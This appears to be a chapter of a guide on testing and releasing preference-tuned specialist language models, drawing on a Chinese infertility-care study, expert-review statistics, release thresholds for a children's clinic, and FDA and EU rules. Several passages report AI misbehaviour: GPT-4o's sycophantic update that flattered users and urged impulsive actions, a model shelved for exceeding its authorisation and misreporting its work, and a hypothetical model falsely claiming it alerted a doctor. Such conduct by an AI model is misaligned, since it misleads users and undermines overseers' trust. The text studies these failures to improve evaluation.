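All the records of a patient or client should go on the same side of the split between training and test data, which a random split does not ensure. Two notes about the same patient share a history, and contracts for one client often reuse the same clauses, so a model can do well on one after training on the other. Where dates are available, the test cases should also be the most recent ones, because guidelines, drugs and laws change and the released model will only be used on future cases.

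*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* started with 19,800 records from a hospital in Chengdu, China, dated 2020 to 2022. Cleaning left 8,201, of which 821 were set aside for the final test. The study also checked that no case identifier appeared in both the test set and the data for preference tuning. That check would miss a couple who came back for a second round of treatment if the hospital filed it as a new case.

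A published test needs a further precaution because its questions can end up in a later model's training data. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) released 1,100 tasks for *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial reasoning, and kept another set private to monitor this.

### Four methods on the same records

The infertility researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical version of Llama 3, to read a patient's record and write its reasoning followed by five decisions: the type of infertility, the initial diagnosis, the treatment (11 kinds), the hormone regimen that stimulates the ovaries (12 kinds) and the starting dose. They then trained the SFT model further with DPO or GRPO on 1,678 samples, chosen partly because the SFT model had got them wrong. The fourth method did not change the SFT model's weights but added treatment guidelines to its prompt.

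| Measure | SFT | SFT with guidelines | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type (accuracy) | 92.6% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Treatment (accuracy) | 73.8% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Hormone regimen (accuracy) | 63.7% | 59.4% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| Average of the three | 76.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| Initial diagnosis, at least one match | 87.5% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| Initial diagnosis, full match | 16.1% | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
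| Average error in starting dose (units) | 43.9 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

GRPO had the highest average, but it led SFT by less than half a point. Its reward covered four of the five decisions. Among those four, GRPO beat SFT only on the treatment, tied on infertility type, and did slightly worse on the regimen and the dose. It also beat SFT on the initial diagnosis, which the reward did not cover.

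Even the gain on treatment could be due to chance. Both models answered the same 821 cases, so the right comparison is a paired test such as McNemar's, which counts only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The difference had a p-value of 0.02, which rose to 0.12 after the researchers corrected for making nine comparisons.

A trivial rule is also a useful baseline. Standard in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was the correct treatment in 483 of the 821 cases, so a program that always recommended it would be right 59% of the time. The SFT model's accuracy of 73.8% is 15 points higher.

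### Abilities lost in training

DPO's average over the three classified decisions was only 0.7 points below SFT's, but the share of cases with at least one correct initial diagnosis fell by more than half. A team that tracked only the average would have missed this drop. The researchers did not establish the cause, but they ruled out too little training, because two passes through the preference data cut treatment accuracy from 75.0% to 12%, and a run of up to ten passes left it at 9.4%, far below the trivial rule's accuracy.

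Tuning can also weaken abilities outside the specialised task. Razin and colleagues' model became less likely to refuse unsafe requests after DPO, and one medical model lost some of its exam knowledge after SFT on answers to patients. A medical team might therefore test how well the model answers general medical questions, does arithmetic, follows a requested format, refuses dangerous requests and handles any second language the team's patients use. The team should fix the list of tests before training, so that nobody can drop one after seeing a bad result.

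This comparison should include the tuned model, the SFT model and the general model from before SFT. If the tuned model is worse at arithmetic than the general model but equal to the SFT model, changing the preference pairs will probably not fix the problem.

### Results by subgroup

GRPO improved results on treatment overall but worsened them for one group of patients. Intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), in which a technician injects a single sperm into the egg, is a common treatment for infertility caused by sperm problems. The counts below, calculated from the study's percentages, show how many cases of each kind the two models identified correctly.

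| Correct treatment | Cases | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IVF | 483 | 418 | 443 |
| Standard ICSI | 96 | 61 | 52 |
| IVF with a short insemination time | 76 | 9 | 12 |
| IVF with embryo testing for a single-gene disorder | 16 | 7 | 10 |
| IVF and ICSI combined | 16 | 1 | 0 |

After GRPO, the model got 25 more standard IVF cases right but nine fewer standard ICSI cases. It may have learned to favour the common treatment in borderline cases, and the researchers suggest something similar. They also point out that semen results appeared only in free text, while the structured fields mostly described the woman, so the model had less information for identifying ICSI cases. Neither explanation has been tested, and the loss of nine cases out of 96 may be partly due to chance.

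Counts also help readers interpret large percentage gains. GRPO's F1 score for single-gene testing rose by 20.9 points, which came from three more correctly identified patients and fewer false recommendations. GRPO got none of the 16 combined-treatment cases right, even though the researchers had added 25 hand-picked training cases for each of two rare categories, including this one.

For the hormone regimen, the SFT model was right 63.7% of the time, but its F1 score averaged over the 12 regimens was only 7.8%. A program that always chose the same regimen would score about 6.5% if that regimen were used in 64% of cases. The model was evidently poor at predicting nearly every regimen except the most common one.

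A team should choose its subgroups before looking at the results. Obvious candidates are patients with rare conditions, patients whose key facts are recorded in free text, and groups for whom a wrong answer does the most harm.

### Blinded comparison by experts

For each case, experts who did not build the model should compare the tuned model's answer, the SFT model's answer and a professional's own work, shown in random order and without names. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which some physicians wrote answers and a separate panel compared them with the models' answers, across 3,500 reviewed responses.

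In the infertility study, two specialists who co-wrote the paper reviewed 100 cases. They compared only SFT and GRPO with the physician's plan, so DPO and the guideline prompt had no expert review. Physicians' notes are terse, which would have revealed which plan was the physician's. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write an explanation for each physician's plan, and specialists edited it. This meant the reviewers saw the physician's decision with a largely machine-written explanation.

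The reviewers chose the SFT model's answer as the best in 51.2% of judgements, GRPO's in 26.2% and the physician's plan in 22.6%. Their ratings on a five-point scale were much closer:

| Quality | SFT | GRPO | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 4.04 | 3.99 | 0.21 |
| Reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 | 0.07 |
| Feasibility of treatment | 4.21 | 4.09 | 0.06 |

None of these differences is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. A 2025 preprint of *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* reported the same gaps in reasoning and feasibility as significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.048 and 0.045, so the 2026 version is the better one to cite.

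The best-answer vote appears more decisive largely because of one reviewer. Head to head, that reviewer preferred SFT to GRPO 77.5% of the time, and the other did so 54% of the time. The two gave the same rating only 41% of the time. They would have agreed about 46% of the time if they had assigned scores at random in the overall proportions, in which 62% of ratings were a 4 and almost all the rest were a 3 or a 5.

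Reviewers flagged hallucinated or unsupported content less often in GRPO's answers (30 of 200 judgements, or 15%) than in SFT's (37 of 200, or 18.5%), but the gap could easily be chance. Most of the flagged content was harmless, such as an invented breast cyst. However, the reviewers classed 10 of the 67 flagged cases as potentially unsafe, even though the average feasibility rating in the study was above 4. An overall rating therefore cannot replace a separate question about severe errors.

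### What the experts' preference measures

The researchers call their result an alignment paradox because training improved the measured decisions but made clinicians trust the answers less. They cite the ratings, the best-answer vote and the decline in ICSI cases as evidence. But the ICSI decline shows that GRPO made more mistakes in one group, which has no bearing on how clinicians saw its reasoning. Without it, the evidence for the paradox is a small gain on automatic measures and a preference held mainly by one reviewer.

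GRPO could plausibly have made the reasoning less clear, because the reward scored only the final decisions. The study does not establish that GRPO damages clinical reasoning, but it gives a hospital good grounds for not choosing GRPO over SFT for half a point of accuracy.

The clinicians' preference is itself a proxy. Reviewers rated the feasibility of the SFT model's plans at 4.23 on average when the starting dose matched the chart exactly, and at 4.19 when it did not. For GRPO, the plans with matching doses scored slightly lower, at 4.07 compared with 4.10. Choosing the charted treatment or regimen made almost no difference either. Perhaps several plans were reasonable for most patients, which would make matching the chart a poor measure of quality. Or perhaps the reviewers were responding to the writing, as the clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' data partly did.

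Patients' outcomes, such as pregnancies and complications, would be the best way to decide between these explanations, but they take months to collect. A quicker check is to add a few fluent answers containing a known dangerous error to the review without telling the experts. If they rate these as highly as the sound answers, their preferences are a poor measure of safety.

### How many cases are enough

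Suppose experts prefer the tuned model in 60 of 100 comparisons, with no ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 6% of the time. The true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%, so the result is encouraging but compatible with no improvement.

Ties weaken the evidence further. If 30 comparisons end in a tie and the rest split 42 to 28, the win rate among decided cases is still 60%, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. If two experts judge the same 100 cases, their 200 judgements are not independent, because some cases favour one model. As with training labels, collecting judgements on new cases is usually more useful than getting second opinions on the same ones.

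A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% needs about 200 comparisons, or nearly 800 if the true win rate is 55%. Most specialist teams can't collect that many, so they may be unable to confirm small improvements.

Severe errors need a different calculation. Suppose experts review 300 answers and find none. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases is

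(1 − p)^300

If the true rate of severe errors is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 answers is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p is about 0.01. A test of 300 answers with no severe errors is therefore still consistent with a true rate of about 1%, or about 20 severe errors a week at 2,000 answers a week. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free answers gives approximately this upper limit, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them.

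The estimate assumes that the reviewers catch every severe error and that the cases resemble real use. If reviewers catch only 80% of severe errors, the upper limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. The upper limit is much higher for any small subgroup, since 15 cases with no severe errors found are compatible with a severe error rate as high as 18%.

Larger reviews exist. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*, clinicians tested 6,924 conversations before OpenAI released its tool for clinicians, and physicians rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If each conversation had one rated response, about 28 responses did not get that rating, and the sample is large enough to put the true rate of such responses between roughly 0.25% and 0.55%. The percentage doesn't show how many of the 28 were dangerous.

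### Validating a judge model

A team can use a judge model for thousands of comparisons if it first checks the judge against experts. Two experts and the judge independently grade the same sample of answers, and the team compares the judge's agreement with each expert to the experts' agreement with each other. Akyürek and colleagues did this on 101 legal and financial tasks. The two experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. Among the judges tested, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 each averaged about 0.60 with the experts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. The researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

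A judge can agree with experts on most comparisons and still be biased towards one of the models. Suppose experts split 100 comparisons evenly between the tuned model and the SFT model. The judge agrees with them on 90 but picks the tuned model in the other ten. The tuned model's measured win rate is then 60%, even though the experts found it no better. A team should therefore count the judge's mistakes in each direction, using answers from the two models being compared.

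The experts who validate the judge should not be the ones who wrote its instructions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google, built a judge that evaluates personal health assistants by answering yes-or-no questions drawn from more than 100 criteria. One group of experts developed the criteria, and a separate panel of six supplied the comparison ratings. The judge reached a kappa of 0.79 with the panel, while an earlier judge that applied broad principles reached 0.43.

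Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the judge's score fell when they corrupted what the assistant received, for example by giving it inappropriate instructions or wrong data about the user. For these two kinds of corruption, the score fell in more than 93% of cases. The test is inexpensive because it needs no expert labels. A team can take a good reply about infant fever, change "three months" to "six months" and see whether the score falls.

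The judge in the final test should come from a different model family from the model that supplied the reward or labelled the preference pairs, because models from one developer may share training data and methods, and so may overrate the same answers. In the infertility study, GPT-4o translated the records into English, wrote the reasoning that the SFT model learned to imitate and judged whether the initial diagnoses matched. The specialists' review was the only part of the evaluation that could reveal a weakness in GPT-4o's criteria for good reasoning, but the specialists saw the human plan with an explanation that GPT-4o had drafted.

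### Expert-written tests in medicine, law and finance

Public tests written by experts cover more of the profession than a team's test set for its own task, so they can reveal that the tuned model has become worse in areas the team did not think to check.

*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) tests models on three ways clinicians use ChatGPT: advice on care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and settled the criteria for each of its 525 cases. The score is adjusted for length, which helps catch a model that preference tuning has made long-winded.

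When OpenAI launched its clinician tool in April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 inside the tool and 48.1 without it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. Their score needs careful interpretation because physicians rarely write long chat answers and may leave out points that the criteria reward.

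*InclusionMed* (2026), a project that reruns medical tests on current models, published newer results in November. It breaks them down by type of work and by skill:

| Model | Diagnosis and assessment | Treatment planning | Patient communication | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 63.3 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.4 | 62.1 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 69.8 | 58.9 |
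| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.4 | 53.8 | 64.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.8 | 39.1 | 61.4 | 21.0 |

GPT-6 Astra scored above 61 in all five types of work, so its overall score must be higher than April's top score of 59.0. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is within 11 points of it on diagnosis but more than 40 points behind on safety and ethics. A team that compared only diagnosis scores would miss the larger gap. The communication scores come from at most 32 cases, so small differences there mean little.

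Hicks and colleagues deliberately increased, by a factor of about 3.5, the share of cases that were difficult for recent OpenAI models, and about a third of the cases involve physicians trying to make the model fail. These scores therefore do not estimate how often a model fails in ordinary practice. Selecting cases that were difficult for OpenAI's models may also distort comparisons with other companies' models.

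The choice of judge may also affect the comparison. In *InclusionMed*, GPT-5.4 grades HealthBench Professional, and GPT-6.1 Sol grades the other reasoning test, in which it also competes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have the highest averages across those two tests. On PhysicianBench, where models carry out tasks in simulated health records and software checks part of the work, GPT-6 Astra completed 46% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62%. The change in ranking doesn't prove favouritism, because the tasks also differ, but it is a good reason to repeat important comparisons with a judge from another model family. It also shows that a model chosen for its written answers may not be the best one for entering orders.

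*PRBench* has 500 legal and 600 financial tasks, written by 182 professionals. Each task is graded on 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to 10. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria they reviewed. On the harder half of the tasks, the best models scored 0.39 out of 1 in finance and 0.37 in law. Those scores date from November 2025, when GPT-5 was among the leading models, so they are a poor guide to current systems.

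Its breakdowns are still useful. On one group of criteria about international tax, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16. On the harder legal tasks, web search raised o3's score from 0.35 to 0.40 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.30 to 0.26. Akyürek and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to models relying on the sources instead of giving a coherent answer. A law firm should therefore test its model with the same search tools its lawyers will use.

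A tuned model with 8 billion parameters will probably score well below the leading systems on both tests. The useful figure for its developer is the difference between the tuned model's scores and the SFT model's, measured with the same prompts, tools and judge.

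## Deciding whether to release the model

A developer should decide before the final test which results would stop a release, and keep to that decision even if experts prefer the tuned model's answers. Otherwise a good average score or the experts' enthusiasm can outweigh a dangerous fault. Almost nobody has published a release decision for a specialised model. The best-documented decisions are OpenAI's, and they concern general models.

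### An update withdrawn within days

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that users sometimes give better ratings to agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so the ratings probably contributed, but this has not been proven.

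Before the release, results generally looked good both in tests of the model's behaviour on fixed prompts and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. No release test measured it, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company released the update despite its testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

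The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. A model trained to win approval would probably do well on such a test whether or not its answers were good.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began returning users to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

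OpenAI also changed its review process so that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good. Previously, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also promised to test for sycophancy, to let volunteers try models early in some cases, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

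### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do more complex work without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that it did worse than its predecessor on both counts.

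Here a gain in one area did not make up for a loss in another. By then OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of models like Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but objects to a private company making it.

### What a specialist team can copy

A specialist team can copy most of this with little extra work. It can test the model using a measure other than the training signal, set a separate limit for each known fault, and be willing to delay a release if testers are uneasy. A hospital can also answer Jackson's objection on a small scale by giving the final decision to a clinician who did not build the model.

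A clinic can't notice a mistake in its model as quickly as OpenAI did. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and many of them could recognise flattery. The clinic might send a few hundred replies a week to parents who can't check them, so it has to find most faults before release.

The failures that stopped Astra matter most for models that act, such as one that enters orders in a health record. But a model that only writes can also misreport what it has done. If it tells a parent that it has alerted the on-call doctor when it has no way to do so, the parent may wait at home for a call that won't come.

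### Setting a threshold for human review

Suppose a children's clinic receives 400 messages a week. Its model decides whether each child needs emergency care, an appointment or care at home, and writes a reply. The clinic wants to send the reply directly when the model's confidence is high and pass the other messages to its nurses, who can handle half of the 400.

The clinic first has to choose the confidence below which a message goes to a nurse. It tries several thresholds on 1,000 older messages that it will not use in the final test. For the DPO-trained model, the results are:

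| Threshold | Messages passed to a nurse | Replies sent directly | Wrong decisions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10.0%) |
| 0.70 | 130 | 870 | 58 (6.7%) |
| 0.85 | 240 | 760 | 35 (4.6%) |
| 0.95 | 360 | 640 | 20 (3.1%) |
| 0.99 | 590 | 410 | 9 (2.2%) |

The first 130 messages passed to a nurse include 42 wrong decisions, or about one in three. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 would pass on another 230 messages but catch only 11 more wrong decisions, or about one in 21. The nurses also couldn't handle that many messages, so the clinic chooses 0.95.

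Each model needs its own threshold, so the clinic has to choose the SFT model's threshold separately, and choose again after any retraining or change of temperature. In this example, the SFT model's threshold is also 0.95.

Human review can also fail, because a nurse who sees a fluent draft first may simply agree with it. The clinic could ask her to record her own decision before opening the draft.

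### A model that wins and still fails

Most wrong decisions are harmless, such as booking an unnecessary appointment. The clinic counts an error as severe if a reply sent directly would keep home a child who needs emergency care. Before testing, it sets limits on the highest error rate that is still plausible given the results. It calculates this rate using the same 95% standard, by which a rate of up to 1% is still plausible after 300 answers with no errors.

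The final test uses 1,000 recent messages. Only about 20 of them concern babies under three months, so the clinic adds 150 more from its archive, along with 150 about children with a long-term illness.

| Test | Limit | SFT model | DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe errors in 1,000 recent messages | Rate below 0.3%, so none allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions among replies sent directly | Rate below 5% | 13 of 520; rate could be 4.0% | 19 of 640; rate could be 4.3% |
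| Severe errors, 150 babies under three months | Rate below 2%, so none allowed | 0 | 3 |
| Severe errors, 150 children with a long-term illness | Rate below 2%, so none allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Messages passed to a nurse | At most 50% | 48% | 36% |

In a blinded comparison, paediatricians prefer the DPO model's reply in 232 of 400 decided cases (58%). The model also saves the nurses about 48 messages a week. It still fails, because its replies would have kept three young babies at home when they needed emergency care.

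Three errors in 150 could be bad luck, since a model with a true error rate of 0.5% would make at least three about 4% of the time. But the true rate could also be about 5%, and the limit exists so that the clinic doesn't release a model on the assumption that the rate is low. With a single weighted score, the preference win and the saved time could have offset the missed emergencies and hidden the problem.

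A strict limit tested on a small sample can reject a model that meets it. Suppose a model's true severe-error rate among young babies is 0.5%, well within the 2% limit. If the test has 150 cases and a single error means failure, that model would fail 53% of the time. With 600 cases, the same limit would allow six errors, and the model would fail only about 3% of the time. But the clinic receives eight such messages a week, so 600 cases would require a year and a half of its archive. The clinic should settle this trade-off before it sees any results.

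It now has three reasonable options. It can release the SFT model, which passed every limit. It can build new preference pairs about young babies and train again. Or it can keep the DPO model and send every message about a young baby to a nurse, however confident the model is. That rule would also have to cover messages that leave out the baby's age, like "My baby has a fever". If these messages and those known to be about young babies make up 6% of all messages, the share sent to nurses rises to at most 42%, which is still within the limit.

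Retraining and the new rule both need a fresh test, because the team designed them after seeing where the model failed. Until that test is done, the clinic should use the SFT model.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on real cases as they arrive, but the clinicians don't see its output. The team later compares the model's decisions with the clinicians' and with what happened to the patients. This can reveal differences between live cases and the test data without putting anyone at risk.

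Kwong, Erdman and colleagues at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto published a clear example in 2022. Their model predicted from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney was obstructed. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the first silent trial, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

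That was an image model, and a language model might handle a change of format better. It could also fail in ways that are harder to notice, for example if the clinic's new message form puts the child's age in a field that never reaches the prompt. A silent trial can't test how people respond to the answers, because nobody reads them in time to act on them.

### Releasing in stages

After the silent trial, the clinic could have nurses review every reply before it goes out. Eight weeks of review would cover 3,200 messages. If none of the confident replies contained a severe error, the highest plausible rate of such errors would fall to about 0.1% of messages, or one every two and a half weeks. A clinic that finds that rate unacceptable should collect more evidence or keep the nurses' review permanently.

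If it goes further, it might send a tenth of the SFT model's confident replies directly to parents. About 21 parents a week would then receive unreviewed replies, instead of 208, which would limit the harm from a fault. But it would take 14 weeks to reach 300 such replies, so this stage would give little evidence of how common rare errors are. It would mainly show how parents respond, including whether they understand the advice and follow it.

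### Monitoring and rollback

Even if a released model's weights stay the same, the messages, the treatment guidelines and the software around the model change. The clinic can have a clinician check 50 randomly chosen direct replies each week. If a new fault causes severe errors in 2% of direct replies, the check has a 64% chance of catching at least one such error in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks. For a fault that affects 0.5% of replies, the chance is only 22% a week.

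The share of messages passed to a nurse takes no extra work to track and responds faster. A jump from 48% to 60% in one week would be far too large to be due to chance. A steady share is only weak evidence that the model is still accurate, because a model can stay just as confident while getting more answers wrong.

To prepare for a rollback, the clinic should store the previous model with its prompt, temperature and threshold, since these only work as a set. It should also decide in advance what will trigger one, such as a single confirmed severe error in a direct reply. It can then immediately start passing every message to a nurse, much as OpenAI's system prompt change limited the damage before the full rollback. Staff also need a list of the parents who received similar replies so they can contact them.

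A team may be tempted to retrain the model on the accepted drafts in its monitoring data. Acceptance is a form of approval, like a thumbs-up, and clinicians in a hurry may accept drafts that match what they already think. The retrained model therefore has to meet the same limits as a new one.

### US rules on planned changes

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The legal definition of a device excludes some software that supports health professionals, but this exclusion would not obviously cover advice sent directly to parents.

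A manufacturer can avoid a fresh application for each update by having the FDA authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should describe each change, set out how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assess the benefits and risks. The August 2025 version keeps these three parts. The guidance is not binding, although it is based partly on binding laws.

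Several of the FDA's recommendations match the clinic's procedure. The manufacturer should set acceptance criteria in advance. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites, which a single clinic would struggle to arrange. The FDA also separates test data from "tuning data", its term for data used to choose between trained models. Messages used to pick a checkpoint or a confidence threshold would count as tuning data, and preference pairs would count as training data.

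A plan can include retraining on new data of the same kind from the same patient population. If the retrained model misses its criteria, releasing it would depart from the plan and probably require a new application first. Selling a device that departs from its authorised plan can lead to seizure or an injunction. Three severe errors would therefore be a legal as well as a medical obstacle to releasing the clinic's DPO model.

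The guidance has no separate rules for preference tuning. A manufacturer could probably describe another round of DPO on new pairs as retraining. Moving from SFT to DPO changes the objective as well as the data, so it would be safer to name that change in the plan or ask the FDA beforehand.

### EU rules on accuracy and modified models

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state in the instructions what that level is and how they measured it. The Act sets no general figure, so providers have to justify their own limits.

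These requirements do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Annex III includes emergency patient triage and the assessment of people's creditworthiness. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the requirements will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The Act as adopted in 2024 put many medical devices in this second group, so anyone releasing a triage tool that is also a medical device needs legal advice on which date applies.

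Fine-tuning can make a company the provider of a general-purpose model, with duties to document it. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. Training Llama 3 8B took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold would be about 2.4 × 10²³. Three passes of DPO over 4,500 pairs of 1,000-token answers take about 10¹⁸ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Almost no specialist team will reach it, and one that did would be responsible only for its modification.

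Under Article 25, a team can much more easily become the provider of a high-risk system, either by substantially modifying one or by repurposing a general system for a high-risk use. A clinic that adapts a general chat model for emergency triage could therefore take on the full set of duties, however little computing it used. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The FDA has a similar arrangement.

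Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after deployment to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. This is the closest the Act comes to regulating preference tuning, which it does not regulate specifically. A model retrained on clinicians' reactions to its own drafts could fall under this rule.
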